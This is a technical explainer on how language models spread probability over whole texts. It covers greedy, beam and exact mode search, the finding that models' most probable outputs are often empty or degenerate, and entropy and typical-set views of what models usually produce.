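# Criteria for describing what a language model can say, beyond its most probable output

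## How a language model spreads probability over whole texts

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and assigns a probability to every text that could follow it. Together these probabilities form the model's output distribution for that prompt. A chatbot's reply is one draw from this distribution, and asking the same question again may produce a different reply. To know what else the model can say, we have to describe the distribution as a whole. It covers far too many texts to read, so any description has to single out some feature of it. The most probable text, or a quick approximation to it, has been a popular choice.

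### Tokens, the chain rule and the tree

Models process text as tokens, which may be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or spaces. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, as Hydari and Iqbal explain in *The Token Not Taken* (2026). The model takes the prompt as a sequence of tokens and computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax then converts the scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials, which makes the results positive and makes them add up to 1. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy example of a customer-service program with four possible next tokens, scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 become probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. The last token is unlikely but still possible, as is every token in a real vocabulary.

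These are probabilities for one token only. To produce a text, a procedure called the decoder picks a token and appends it, the model computes fresh probabilities for the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the decoder picks a special end symbol. The probability of a complete output *y* after a prompt *x* follows from the chain rule of probability:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

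Here $y_t$ is the token at position *t*, $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of output tokens before it, and the final token $y_T$ is the end symbol. Every factor is at most 1, so adding a token never raises the product. If a hundred tokens each have a probability of 0.9, the product is about 0.00003. Long texts therefore have tiny probabilities even when every token in them is likely.

The end symbol also determines whether the probabilities of all finite texts add up to 1. They do only if the model is certain to stop eventually, a condition that Aboulalaâ (2026) states in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. Otherwise, some of the probability goes to endless texts.

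The possible texts and their probabilities can be pictured as a tree. The prompt is the root, each branch adds one token and carries that token's probability, and each complete text is a leaf whose probability is the product of the probabilities on the branches leading to it. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) points out that two models with the same vocabulary share the same tree and differ only in how they distribute probability over it. Rios-Sialer adds that most research looks only at one greedy path (defined below) through the tree or at a handful of sampled texts.

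Every partial text starts a subtree with its own output distribution, which can differ greatly from the distribution at the root. Rios-Sialer asked the model Claude 3.5 Haiku for a very short love story about a nurse, collected about 200 stories from each of several starting points, and had three other models judge who the characters were. From the bare prompt, the average score for a same-sex couple was 0.000. When he forced the story to open with "At the altar, the nurse and his partner", the score rose to 0.199. The tree already contained these stories, but under a branch that the model almost never took by itself.

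### Finding or drawing a text

The mode is the single most probable complete output. Greedy decoding takes the most probable next token at every step, and it is easy to suppose that this must lead to the mode. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, class it as an approximation only, and a tree with two steps is enough to show why. Suppose the prompt calls for a two-word reply to an invitation, and the model gives these probabilities:

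| First token | Second token | Whole reply |
|---|---|---|
| "Maybe" (0.6) | "later" (0.4) | 0.24 |
| "Maybe" (0.6) | "tomorrow" (0.3) | 0.18 |
| "Maybe" (0.6) | "not" (0.3) | 0.18 |
| "No" (0.4) | "thanks" (0.9) | 0.36 |
| "No" (0.4) | "way" (0.1) | 0.04 |

Greedy decoding picks "Maybe" first because its probability is 0.6, against 0.4 for "No". It then picks "later", which gives a reply with probability 0.24. The mode is "No thanks", at 0.36. "Maybe" is the more probable first token because three fairly likely replies begin with it, but its probability is divided among them. Greedy decoding never revises an earlier token, so it can miss a more probable reply that starts with a less probable token, as *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical account of the subject, notes.

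Beam search reduces this risk. It keeps a fixed number of partial texts, extends each by every possible token, and retains the most probable results. With a beam of two, it would keep both "Maybe" and "No" in the example, compare all five replies and return "No thanks". It would still miss a mode that began with the third most probable token, because that token would be dropped at the first step. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Tokens* that beam search finds more probable texts than greedy decoding does, but is not guaranteed to find the most probable one. Users often adjust the score for length because the product of token probabilities favours short texts. In machine translation, the exact mode was often an empty text.

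Plain sampling draws each token at random with the model's unaltered probabilities, instead of searching for a high-probability text. By the chain rule, the chance of drawing a complete text equals the probability the model assigns to it, so on average "No thanks" comes up in 36 replies out of 100 and "Maybe later" in 24. Plain sampling is therefore well suited to studying the output distribution, and Aboulalaâ recommends it for that purpose. It is less good at producing text that people want to read. If implausible tokens hold 3% of the probability at each step, as Aboulalaâ supposes, a 500-token sample will almost certainly contain at least one, and every later token will be conditioned on that mistake.

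Two common settings are meant to deal with this. Temperature divides the raw scores by a number *T* before the softmax, which is equivalent to raising every next-token probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling. At *T* = 1 nothing changes. Lower values favour the most probable token and approach greedy decoding as *T* nears zero, while higher values even out the probabilities and so raise the entropy, a measure of spread. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy case, the most probable token has a probability of 0.637 at *T* = 1, 0.869 at *T* = 0.5 and 0.453 at *T* = 2. Top-p truncation, or nucleus sampling, keeps the fewest top-ranked tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold *p*, such as 0.9, and sets all the others to zero before rescaling. It keeps fewer tokens where the model strongly favours one or two.

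Both settings work on one token at a time, so they generally do not pick out the most probable whole texts, as *When are likely answers right?* (2026) observes. In the invitation example, lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the probability of the mode, "No thanks", from 0.36 to about 0.30 and raises that of the greedy reply, "Maybe later", to about 0.33. Squaring and rescaling the five whole-reply probabilities would instead raise "No thanks" to about 0.51. Top-p truncation at 0.9 does not change the first step but removes "way" after "No", so "No way" goes from unlikely to impossible. By contrast, changing the temperature leaves every text with some probability, however small.

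Herbold and Lemmerich (2026) say in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* that choosing a temperature effectively means using a different language model. Any measurement of an output distribution therefore has to be reported with its settings. Even with the same settings, the measurement may not be reproducible. Hydari and Iqbal note that greedy decoding produces identical output only under fixed numerical conditions, and that in a commercial service the mix of requests a machine processes together can shift the probabilities slightly.

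Aboulalaâ reports that, as of 2026, beam search has disappeared from conversational systems, which now normally use sampling with temperature and top-p truncation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all set the default temperature of their programming interfaces to 1.0, and DeepSeek reports a temperature of 0.6 with *p* at 0.95. Some developers have since stopped letting users choose these settings. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page lists 1.0 as the only temperature the model accepts and 0.99 as the lowest *p*. For the newer Fable 5.2, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells users to omit both settings.

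### Base models and post-trained models

The probabilities on the same tree can differ greatly between stages of a model's training. A base model has learned only to predict the next token across a very large body of text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes base models as treating an instruction as text to complete, so a base model might well follow a quiz question with another quiz question.

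Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book, describes the usual stages. In supervised fine-tuning the model learns to imitate examples of instructions with good responses. In preference tuning it learns from pairs of its own answers in which people, or a smaller network used in their place, have marked the preferred one. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards the model attempts tasks whose outcome a program can check, such as a sum with a known answer or code that must pass tests.

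For the common form of preference tuning that maximises a reward while penalising departure from the starting model, Aboulalaâ and Welleck and colleagues both give the ideal result as a formula:

$$p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here *r* is the reward for the output and β sets the strength of the penalty. If two outputs start out equally probable and their rewards differ by β, the one with the higher reward ends up about 2.7 times as probable. The new distribution still includes the old one as a factor, so an output that was extremely improbable needs a very large reward to become common. Real training only approximates this ideal distribution.

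Raising the probability of rewarded outputs lowers the probability of others. Rios-Sialer cites several studies in which post-trained models produced a narrower range of outputs than their base models. To see when such a change happens, researchers need the model from every stage of training, which a few developers provide. *Represented but misread* (2026) followed three open base models, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5, through the versions their developers released after each step of post-training.

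### Why every description needs a criterion

Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible sequences of 20 tokens, and Aboulalaâ puts the number of 100-token texts at roughly 10⁴⁷⁰. Current models can write much longer texts. Claude Fable 5.2 can produce up to 128,000 tokens per request, according to Anthropic's guide. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible outputs of that length would have about 600,000 digits.

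Computing the probability of one given text is easy by comparison. It takes one next-token distribution per position, or about five million numbers for a text of 100 tokens. But nobody can go through all the texts, so there is no direct way to find which is the most probable, how many are correct, or how much probability the false ones have in total. Models that write out reasoning before they answer are harder still, because the probability of a particular answer is then a sum over every piece of reasoning that could have come before it.

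Outsiders often cannot see a model's probabilities either. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message that the interface does not supply log-probabilities for reasoning models, although GPT-5.1 still returned some. Claude Fable 5.2 also refuses requests in which the user writes the start of the reply, so Rios-Sialer's method of starting from a chosen branch cannot be used with it. Outsiders have to study such models by sampling their outputs.

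Anyone describing the distribution therefore has to decide what to look for. Rios-Sialer lists the mean, the mode, the median and the greedy path as candidates and warns that the mean and the mode can lie far apart. To use a mean, the analyst also has to choose how to score each text. Herbold and Lemmerich ask analysts to state whether they care about the exact wording, the meaning, the style or the correctness of the outputs. "Edinburgh" and "Edinborough" are different replies to a question about Scotland's capital if wording matters, but if meaning matters they belong to one equivalence class, a group of outputs that count as the same for the purpose at hand.

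Welleck and colleagues suppose that a user has some measure of how acceptable an output, or a set of outputs, is. The measure may apply to a set because a user may want several different summaries to choose from rather than one correct solution. Usually nobody knows how to compute this measure, so a decoding method has to use a stand-in, such as the model's own probability. Whether that probability is a good stand-in for a given purpose is an empirical question.

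### A small invented distribution

Real output distributions are too large to write down, but an invented one can be small enough to check every criterion by hand. Suppose the prompt is a puzzle whose correct answer is 12, and that the model can produce only 172 different strings:

| Output | Number of strings | Probability of each | Probability together |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
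| Worked solutions ending in 12 (correct) | 40 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Worked solutions ending in 15 (wrong) | 30 | 0.015 | 0.45 |
| Assorted other strings | 100 | 0.00099 | 0.099 |
| A false statement that a calculator confirmed the answer | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The forty correct solutions differ in wording or method, as do the thirty wrong ones, so each has its own leaf in the tree. "I don't know" is always the same string, so all of its probability sits on a single leaf. That makes it the mode, although the model produces it only once in twenty plain samples. Whole-text probabilities alone do not determine which string greedy decoding would return, because that depends on how the probabilities divide token by token.

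## What searches for the most probable output have found

In the invented distribution, the most probable output is "I don't know", but 85% of outputs work through to an answer and 40% reach the correct one. Someone who saw only the most probable output would think the model couldn't help with the puzzle. Exact searches of real models have found a similar pattern, and the most probable output is often even less informative.

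### The case for the mode

The mode is attractive as a summary partly because its definition involves no temperature, threshold or random seed, so unless two outputs tie, everyone who searches the same distribution correctly will find the same string. Choosing the mode also seems to follow from how models learn. Training raises the probability of the texts in the training data, and *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar, 2022) gives this as the reason people so often search a trained model for its most probable output.

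For some tasks, there is a stronger argument for choosing the mode, which the field calls maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding. If only one string has any value, and the model's probabilities are an accurate guide to which one it is, choosing the mode gives the best chance of being right. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, accept this reasoning for simple classification, where the output is a single label and one label usually has most of the probability. They reject it for translation, where a sentence can be translated well in many ways and even the most probable translations together may have very little probability.

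### How exact search works

Nobody can check every possible output, but when outputs are short, a search can find the mode with certainty while skipping nearly all of them. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) introduced such a method for neural machine translation (NMT). Adding a token never raises a text's probability, so the search can skip every output that begins with a partial text less probable than a complete text it has already found.

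The method starts with an ordinary beam search. The probability of the text it finds is a lower bound on the probability of the mode. The method then searches the tree depth-first, following one branch as far as it can before backing up to try the next. It drops any partial text whose probability falls below the bound, along with all its continuations. When it reaches a complete text that beats the bound, that text's probability becomes the new bound. When no branches remain, the text that set the last bound is the mode.

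In the invitation example, suppose the greedy reply, "Maybe later", sets the starting bound at 0.24. "Maybe" has a probability of 0.6, which is above the bound, so the search checks the other replies that begin with it but finds nothing better. "No", at 0.4, is also above the bound, and among the replies that begin with it the search finds "No thanks" at 0.36, which becomes the new bound. "No way" falls below that. If the tree had a third opening with a probability of 0.2, the search could discard every reply that began that way without examining them.

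At each step, Stahlberg and Byrne's program tries the end symbol first, because this completes a text at once and often raises the bound early. At the first step, this produces the empty output, which contains no words. If the empty output has a probability of 0.0004, the search can immediately ignore every partial text less probable than that.

The work needed depends on how many partial texts stay above the bound. In *MAP's not dead yet* (2023), Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel applied the method to models with seven billion parameters, more than 20 times as large as the other models they searched. Some searches went hundreds of tokens deep, so storing the model's intermediate results for every point on the path would have used too much memory. They saved the full results only where the search returned to try another branch, so the program could run on one graphics processor.

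### Empty translations and empty replies

Stahlberg and Byrne used exact search to find an English–German translation system's most probable output for each of the 2,169 sentences in a news test set. For 51.8% of them, that output was the empty string. Exact search scored 2.1 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation that runs from 0 to 100. Greedy decoding scored 29.3, and beam search with a beam of ten scored 30.3.

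Greedy decoding never produced an empty translation, so the end symbol was never the most probable first token. But an empty translation needs only that one unlikely token, while the probability of a real translation is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, which is often smaller. This product tends to shrink as sentences get longer, and the most probable translation was empty for almost all source sentences of more than 40 tokens.

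Greedy decoding and beam search therefore worked well partly because they often missed the mode, the most probable translation. Greedy decoding missed it for 73.6% of the sentences and beam search for 57.7%. Widening the beam to 100 made the search ten times slower and still missed 53.6% of the modes. Wider beams also lowered the BLEU score, because they found shorter translations. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that a standard translation system needs "just the right amount of beam search errors", which they considered highly unsatisfactory.

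Yoshida and colleagues later looked for the same thing in language models. They searched for three models' most probable responses to 1,000 instructions from a public collection. The models were LLaMA-7B, a base model, and Alpaca and Guanaco, which were made by fine-tuning it on instructions or conversations. They also searched MarianMT, a Chinese–English translation model, and a small GPT-2 model fine-tuned to write the last sentence of a five-sentence story.

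| Model | Task | Prompts with an empty mode | Search by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer Base | English–German translation | 51.8% | Stahlberg and Byrne |
| Transformer Big | English–German translation | 25.8% | Stahlberg and Byrne |
| MarianMT | Chinese–English translation | 57.7% | Yoshida and colleagues |
| GPT-2 (345M) | Story endings | 28.7% | Yoshida and colleagues |
| LLaMA-7B | Instructions | 70.7% | Yoshida and colleagues |
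| Alpaca-7B | Instructions | 16% | Yoshida and colleagues |
| Guanaco-7B | Instructions | 7.7% | Yoshida and colleagues |

Alpaca and Guanaco were fine-tuned on examples that always contained a full response. This lowered the average probability of an empty response from about 1 in 9,000 for LLaMA to 1 in 56,000 for Alpaca and 1 in 400,000 for Guanaco. An empty response was still Guanaco's most probable output for one prompt in thirteen.

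Whether the mode was empty also depended on the kind of prompt. LLaMA's non-empty modes mostly came from questions with a single short answer, such as the name of Google's email service. Alpaca and Guanaco tended to have empty modes for open-ended requests, such as how to explain mathematics to children. Some of the non-empty modes were useless too. LLaMA's often repeated the prompt, and Guanaco's were often a piece of it.

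For longer texts, researchers have had to rely on beam search, which shows the same tendencies but does not prove what the mode is. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-2 the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes. With a beam of 32, the continuation ended up repeating the name of a Mexican university endlessly. With beams of 64 or more, the most probable continuation the search found was to stop immediately. They traced the loops to a feedback effect, in which each repetition of a phrase raised the probability of the next one. Once the tokens of a loop have probabilities close to 1, further repetitions hardly lower the probability of the whole text, while a new sentence would lower it much more.

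### What the same distributions look like when sampled

A distribution can be good even if its mode, the single most probable output, is bad. An empty translation with a probability of 0.0004 is the mode if every other string is less probable, but plain sampling will produce it only about four times in 10,000. Aboulalaâ makes the general point with a process that has two possible outcomes at each step, one with a probability of 0.8. The most probable long sequence repeats that outcome at every step, but in nearly all the long sequences the process produces, it occurs at about 80% of the steps.

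Eikema and Aziz tested how far this applies to translation. They trained systems to translate English to and from German, Nepali and Sinhala. For each source sentence, they drew 1,000 plain samples and added up the probabilities of the distinct translations. On sentences held out from the training data, the samples covered an average of 16.4% to 57.8% of the total probability, depending on the language pair and direction. Coverage was lower on separate test sets, at 6.9% to 9.1% for German and 0.2% to 0.9% for Nepali and Sinhala. For Sinhala–English, all 1,000 samples were different for 87.3% of the test sentences.

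The empty string appeared at least once in 1,000 samples for 7.2% to 29.1% of the held-out sentences, and 1.2 times on average when it appeared. Eikema and Aziz acknowledge that it may well have been the most probable output for many of these sentences, but it was still rare. Beam search outputs were often rare too. On the Nepali and Sinhala test sets, the 1,000 samples included the beam search translation for fewer than one sentence in ten.

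Eikema and Aziz compared the samples with human translations on sentence length, single words, pairs of neighbouring words, and pairs of words in the same order but not necessarily adjacent. In most cases the samples were closer to the human translations than beam search outputs were, usually because the beam search outputs were too short. Stahlberg and Byrne had described the empty modes as a massive failure of the models. Eikema and Aziz's results suggest that a good part of the failure comes from looking at the mode, since the distributions as a whole reproduced the statistics of human translation fairly well.

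A single random sample was still a worse translation on average than beam search's output, scoring up to 14.4 points lower on METEOR, another measure of overlap with a human translation. But if someone who knew the human translation picked the best of several samples, it usually beat beam search. This took between 5 and 25 samples, depending on the system. The distribution contained good translations, but none was probable enough to stand out. Eikema and Aziz propose choosing the sample that agrees best with all the others, a rule called minimum Bayes risk decoding.

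### How a perfect model can have a bad mode

One might still expect the problem to disappear as models improve. Yoshida and colleagues argue that it need not, because even a model that has learned its data perfectly can have a bad mode. Suppose that a prompt has *N* equally good responses, but that a small fraction ε of the training examples are bad, and that these are spread equally over *M* bad strings. A perfect model gives each good response a probability of (1 − ε)/*N* and each bad string ε/*M*. A bad string becomes the mode when

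$$\frac{\varepsilon}{M} > \frac{1-\varepsilon}{N}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \varepsilon > \frac{1}{1+N/M}.$$

If a short sentence has 20 good translations and there are 10 bad strings, the threshold for bad data is 1/(1 + 2), or one third. With 30% bad data, each good translation has a probability of 0.035 and each bad string 0.03, so the mode is still a good translation. When a task has so few good outputs, the mode can stay good despite a lot of noise.

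If there are 2¹⁰⁰ good ways to write the abstract of a scientific paper, and the same 10 bad strings, the threshold drops to about 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. Even if only one training example in a trillion is bad, each bad string is still about 10¹⁷ times as probable as any particular good abstract. Sampling from this model would produce a bad string once in a trillion draws, but searching for the mode would produce one every time.

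Yoshida and colleagues call such strings low-entropy distractors. One of them can be the mode because their probability is concentrated on a few strings, while the much larger probability of good responses is divided among very many. "I don't know" is the mode of the invented distribution for the same reason. In practice, some good responses are more probable than others, but a bad string is still the mode whenever it is more probable than every good response.

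In MarianMT, the probability of an empty translation fell as the source sentence grew longer, yet the most probable output was empty more often. According to Yoshida's thesis, *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), the argument predicts this pattern. The number of good translations grows exponentially with length, so each one's share of the probability shrinks exponentially, while the probability of the empty string falls only moderately.

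Another kind of noise ruins samples but leaves the mode intact. Suppose a model has perfectly learned a collection of 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled. A sample contains ten errors on average, and the chance that it contains none is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁻⁵, roughly one in 38,000. (Yoshida and colleagues print 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is the chance that every word is wrong.) But each word is more likely to be right than wrong, so the most probable story has no errors. The errors are spread over an enormous number of strings, each less probable than the corresponding clean story.

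Whether sampling or searching for the mode looks better depends on the kind of noise. Lowering the temperature or using top-p truncation protects samples against scattered errors, but there is no comparable standard way to protect the mode against a few recurring strings.

### Modes with a condition attached

Yoshida and colleagues suggest setting the distractors aside and looking for the most probable output among those that remain. If the trouble is empty or truncated text, one can fix the number of tokens *L* and search for

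$$\arg\max_{y}\; p(y \mid x,\ |y| = L).$$

They did this for MarianMT and the GPT-2 story model. One of the Chinese inputs was a headline about a bombing in Thailand in which four people died. These are its most probable translations at several lengths, with the reported log-probabilities converted into chances:

| Length in tokens | Most probable translation | Chance in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any | (empty) | 37 |
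| 4 | Four people died | 9.9 |
| 6 | Four people were killed. | 5.7 |
| 8 | In Thailand, four people died. | 3.1 |
| 10 | A bomb blast in Thailand killed four people. | 2.4 |
| 12 | The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people. | 6.8 |

The full 12-token sentence is a good translation, and the empty string is only about five times as probable. For the story model, Yoshida and colleagues printed 30 conditional modes for randomly chosen stories, and all were grammatical and fitted the story. This is good evidence that high probability does not itself make text bad.

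The evidence stops at 12 tokens because searching for longer outputs took too much computation. Fixing the length removes the high bound that the empty string provides, so the search has to go much deeper before it can discard anything. Even within that limit, the results are more mixed for long inputs. When the length is fixed at 12 tokens, MarianMT's mode for a sentence about a steel company breaks off at "could still sell the" because the full sentence cannot fit. At ten tokens, the empty string is still excluded, but the mode for the same sentence is "Chargé d'affaires a.i.", an unrelated phrase from diplomatic documents.

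Stahlberg and Byrne had earlier tried constraining length with their German system. When they required translations to be more than a quarter as long as the source, the modes clustered between 0.3 and 0.5 of the source length, so a general bias towards short translations remained after the empty string was removed. When they fixed the length to that of the human translation, exact search scored 37.9 BLEU against 37.0 for beam search, on the 48.3% of the test set for which they reported this comparison. That length is unknown when translating a new sentence. The usual remedy, dividing the log-probability by the length of the output, can be used without it, but exact search then scored 36.4, slightly below ordinary beam search.

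Other distractors, such as repeated prompts in LLaMA-7B's output, require different conditions. Yoshida and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate the probability that a partial text would become a good response, and added the logarithm of that estimate to the beam search score. Human raters preferred the resulting responses to those of ordinary beam search in 55.0% of cases and the ordinary ones in 30.5%, with the rest tied. But the classifier had learned what counts as good from a separate model trained to score responses. Such a search depends on an outside judgement of quality, so the mode loses much of its appeal as a summary that involves no choices.

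### Which tasks have good modes

The noise argument implies that the mode should do better on tasks with few good outputs. Stahlberg and colleagues tested this by comparing translation with correcting grammatical errors, using the same network design for both. To measure an input's uncertainty, they took several people's translations or corrections of it and divided the average number of edits needed to turn one into another by their average length. Translation was far more uncertain by this measure.

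Probability was much more concentrated in grammar correction than in translation. In grammar correction, the most probable output (the mode) had an average probability of about 40%. On one of the two correction test sets, the ten most probable outputs that beam search found held more than half the probability for around three quarters of the sentences. In translation, very few sentences reached that level, even with 1,000 outputs. For grammar correction, a beam wider than ten always found the mode, and widening it did not reduce quality. In translation, a beam of 500 still missed the mode for more than a fifth of the sentences, and quality dropped sharply with wide beams. Exact search also took less computation for grammar correction. A budget of 1,000 partial texts was enough for almost every correction but for only about half of the translations.

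The same relation held across individual sentences, but it was weaker. The rank correlation between a sentence's uncertainty and greedy decoding's failure to find its mode was between 0.18 and 0.24, where 1 would be a perfect match. Uncertainty is therefore a poor guide to which sentences have useful modes, although it is a good guide to which tasks do.

Noise in the training data is unlikely to be the only cause. *The Effect of Generalisation on the Inadequacy of the Mode* (Eikema, 2024) cites a 2020 experiment by Shi and colleagues in which a translation model gave empty outputs more probability than the human translations, even though its training data contained no empty translations. Yoshida and colleagues also regard the empty modes of their story model as a model error, because its training stories were clean. They suspect that fine-tuning did not fully erase what the original GPT-2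 had learned about where texts end.

Eikema hypothesises that bad modes are a side effect of generalisation, and presents the idea as untested. Training data usually contains only one continuation of any given context, and most contexts a model is used on are new. To predict anything, the model has to treat different contexts as alike and pool what followed them. If "He painted the old" and "He repaired the old" share a representation, words that followed either one in training become more probable after both. Some of this pooling will be linguistically wrong, and the errors spread probability over continuations that no person would write. Over many tokens, this leaves each good text with so little probability that a small amount of noise can make a bad text more probable.

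*Mode recovery in neural autoregressive sequence modeling* (Kulikov, Welleck and Cho, 2021) partly supports the idea that good modes can disappear without any contamination. Kulikov and colleagues built an artificial language with seven tokens and sequences of at most ten tokens. It had about 12 million possible sequences, few enough to compute the probability of each. They drew training data from a known distribution, trained small networks on it, and ranked the sequences by probability at each stage. They then counted how far down each later ranking they had to go to include all the most probable sequences of the original distribution. Some of these were hard to recover even from a training set of 500,000 sequences, before any model had been trained on it. The problem was worst when the original distribution mixed regular patterns with arbitrary exceptions, as Kulikov and colleagues think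 real language does. Training sometimes made recovery harder and sometimes easier.

### Newer models

All these exact searches used models that are now several generations old. LLaMA-7B dates from early 2023, and nobody appears to have published an exact mode search on a model released in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work, *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026), describes a method that searches only part of the decoding tree for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models. The method explores branches in a fixed order and completes each one greedily, so it is not guaranteed to find the mode.

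Widening the beam has had mixed effects in newer systems. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) tested whether the chat model Command R answered in the language the user asked for when the prompt was in a different one. For languages outside the Indo-European family, the pass rate fell from 73.9% with greedy decoding to 65.6% with a beam of ten. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) compared greedy decoding with a beam of seven when the translation model NLLB-200 translated from English into 124 languages. The wider beam helped for roughly half of them.

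We therefore cannot assume that the empty-mode rates of 2019 and 2023 hold for current models. Post-training may have made an empty reply extremely improbable. But current models also write much longer outputs, and a reply of 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶. Even a very improbable empty reply, short refusal or stock phrase could be more probable than that.

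### What the mode does reveal

Even when the mode's text is uninformative, its probability is useful because no other output can have a higher one. The empty translation of the Thai headline was the mode and had a probability of 0.00037, so the distribution must contain over 2,700 different strings. In the invented distribution, the mode has a probability of 0.05, so there must be at least 20. A mode with a probability of 0.4, which is usual in grammar correction, shows that one output dominates.

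The mode can also reveal strings that recur in the training data. For 46 of the 1,000 instructions, Alpaca's mode was "<nooutput>". Its training data included such placeholders instead of real answers to some instructions, such as requests for a picture. Diplomatic boilerplate in a translation about steel probably has a similar origin. Eikema and Aziz describe a related finding from 2018 by Ott and colleagues. When some of the "translations" in the training data were copies of the source sentence, wider beams produced such copies more often.

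Researchers now use high-probability search to look for memorised text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) applied it to Llama 2 models and *Winnie the Pooh*, adding up the probabilities of continuations that matched the book exactly or almost exactly. For passages the search could extract, the average total probability changed by less than 5% across the beam widths tested.

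## Typical outputs and the effective number of continuations

The most probable output is often one that the model hardly ever produces. We can also describe the outputs it usually produces by how probable they are. For long texts, this probability is fairly definite, and it gives a rough count of how many different texts share most of the total probability.

### Surprisal and entropy

The surprisal of an output, also called its information content, is the negative logarithm of its probability. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits. Each halving of the probability adds one bit, so an output with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. The surprisal of a text is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens, because logarithms turn products into sums.

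Entropy is the average surprisal of outputs drawn from the distribution:

$$H = -\sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\,\log_2 p(y \mid x)$$

If *n* outputs are equally probable, the entropy is log₂ *n*. Running this backwards, 2 to the power *H* gives an effective number of outputs, meaning how many equally probable outputs would have the same entropy. For the invented distribution the sum works out as follows:

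| Output | Surprisal of each string (bits) | Probability together | Contribution to entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" (the mode) | 4.32 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Correct solutions | 6.64 | 0.40 | 2.66 |
| Wrong solutions | 6.06 | 0.45 | 2.73 |
| Assorted other strings | 9.98 | 0.099 | 0.99 |
| False statement about a calculator | 9.97 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

Apart from rounding, the contributions add up to 6.60 bits, or about 97 effective strings out of 172. Each correct solution has almost exactly the average surprisal, and the mode's surprisal is 2.28 bits lower. The 70 worked solutions, right and wrong, are the only outputs whose surprisal is within 0.6 bits of the entropy, and together they hold 85% of the probability.

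### Why the most probable sequence is almost never seen

In a distribution this small, the width of that band is an arbitrary choice, but it matters much less for long sequences. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) has an example that helps to show this. Suppose a coin lands heads with a probability of 0.7, and we flip it 20 times. The most probable sequence is 20 heads, with a probability of 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. Any particular sequence of 14 heads and 6 tails is 161 times less probable. But there are 38,760 such sequences, so together they occur 19% of the time, and sequences with 13, 14 or 15 heads occur 53% of the time.

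If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the entropy of one flip is 0.88 bits, so 20 flips have an entropy of 17.6 bits. A sequence with 14 heads has exactly this surprisal, while 20 heads has a surprisal of only 10.3 bits. As the sequence gets longer, the share of heads is more likely to be close to 70%. The chance that between 60% and 80% of the flips are heads is 78% for 20 flips, 98% for 100 and practically 100% for 1,000. Every sequence in that range has a surprisal per flip within about 0.12 bits of the entropy of one flip.

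The typical set makes this precise. For sequences of length *T* and a chosen tolerance ε, it contains every sequence that satisfies

$$\left|-\frac{1}{T}\log_2 p(y_1,\dots,y_T) - H\right| < \varepsilon,$$

where *H* is now the entropy per symbol. The asymptotic equipartition property is the theorem that, for a suitable process and a long enough sequence, the typical set holds nearly all the probability. It contains roughly 2 to the power *TH* sequences. The mode usually lies outside it, since one sequence adds almost nothing to the total however it compares with any other single sequence.

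The same arithmetic applies to tokens. Aboulalaâ supposes that the leading token has a probability of 0.45 at every step. Plain sampling would then choose the leading token seven times in a row in about one draw in 270.

### How far the theorem holds for text

*Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) sets out the standard theorem's two requirements for language. The process must be stationary, meaning that the probabilities of the next symbol depend on the preceding symbols and not on the position in the sequence. It must also be ergodic, which means roughly that one sufficiently long sample is enough to determine all its statistics. A model that stops after an end symbol is not ergodic, because no other token can follow that symbol. Models that use their whole context may not be stationary. Without both properties, a single entropy per token is not guaranteed to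 exist.

*Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2024) proves a weaker version without either requirement. At each position of a sampled text, the model has a next-token distribution with its own entropy. As the text grows, its average surprisal per token approaches the average of those entropies. The proof assumes only that no token the model can produce has a probability below some fixed minimum.

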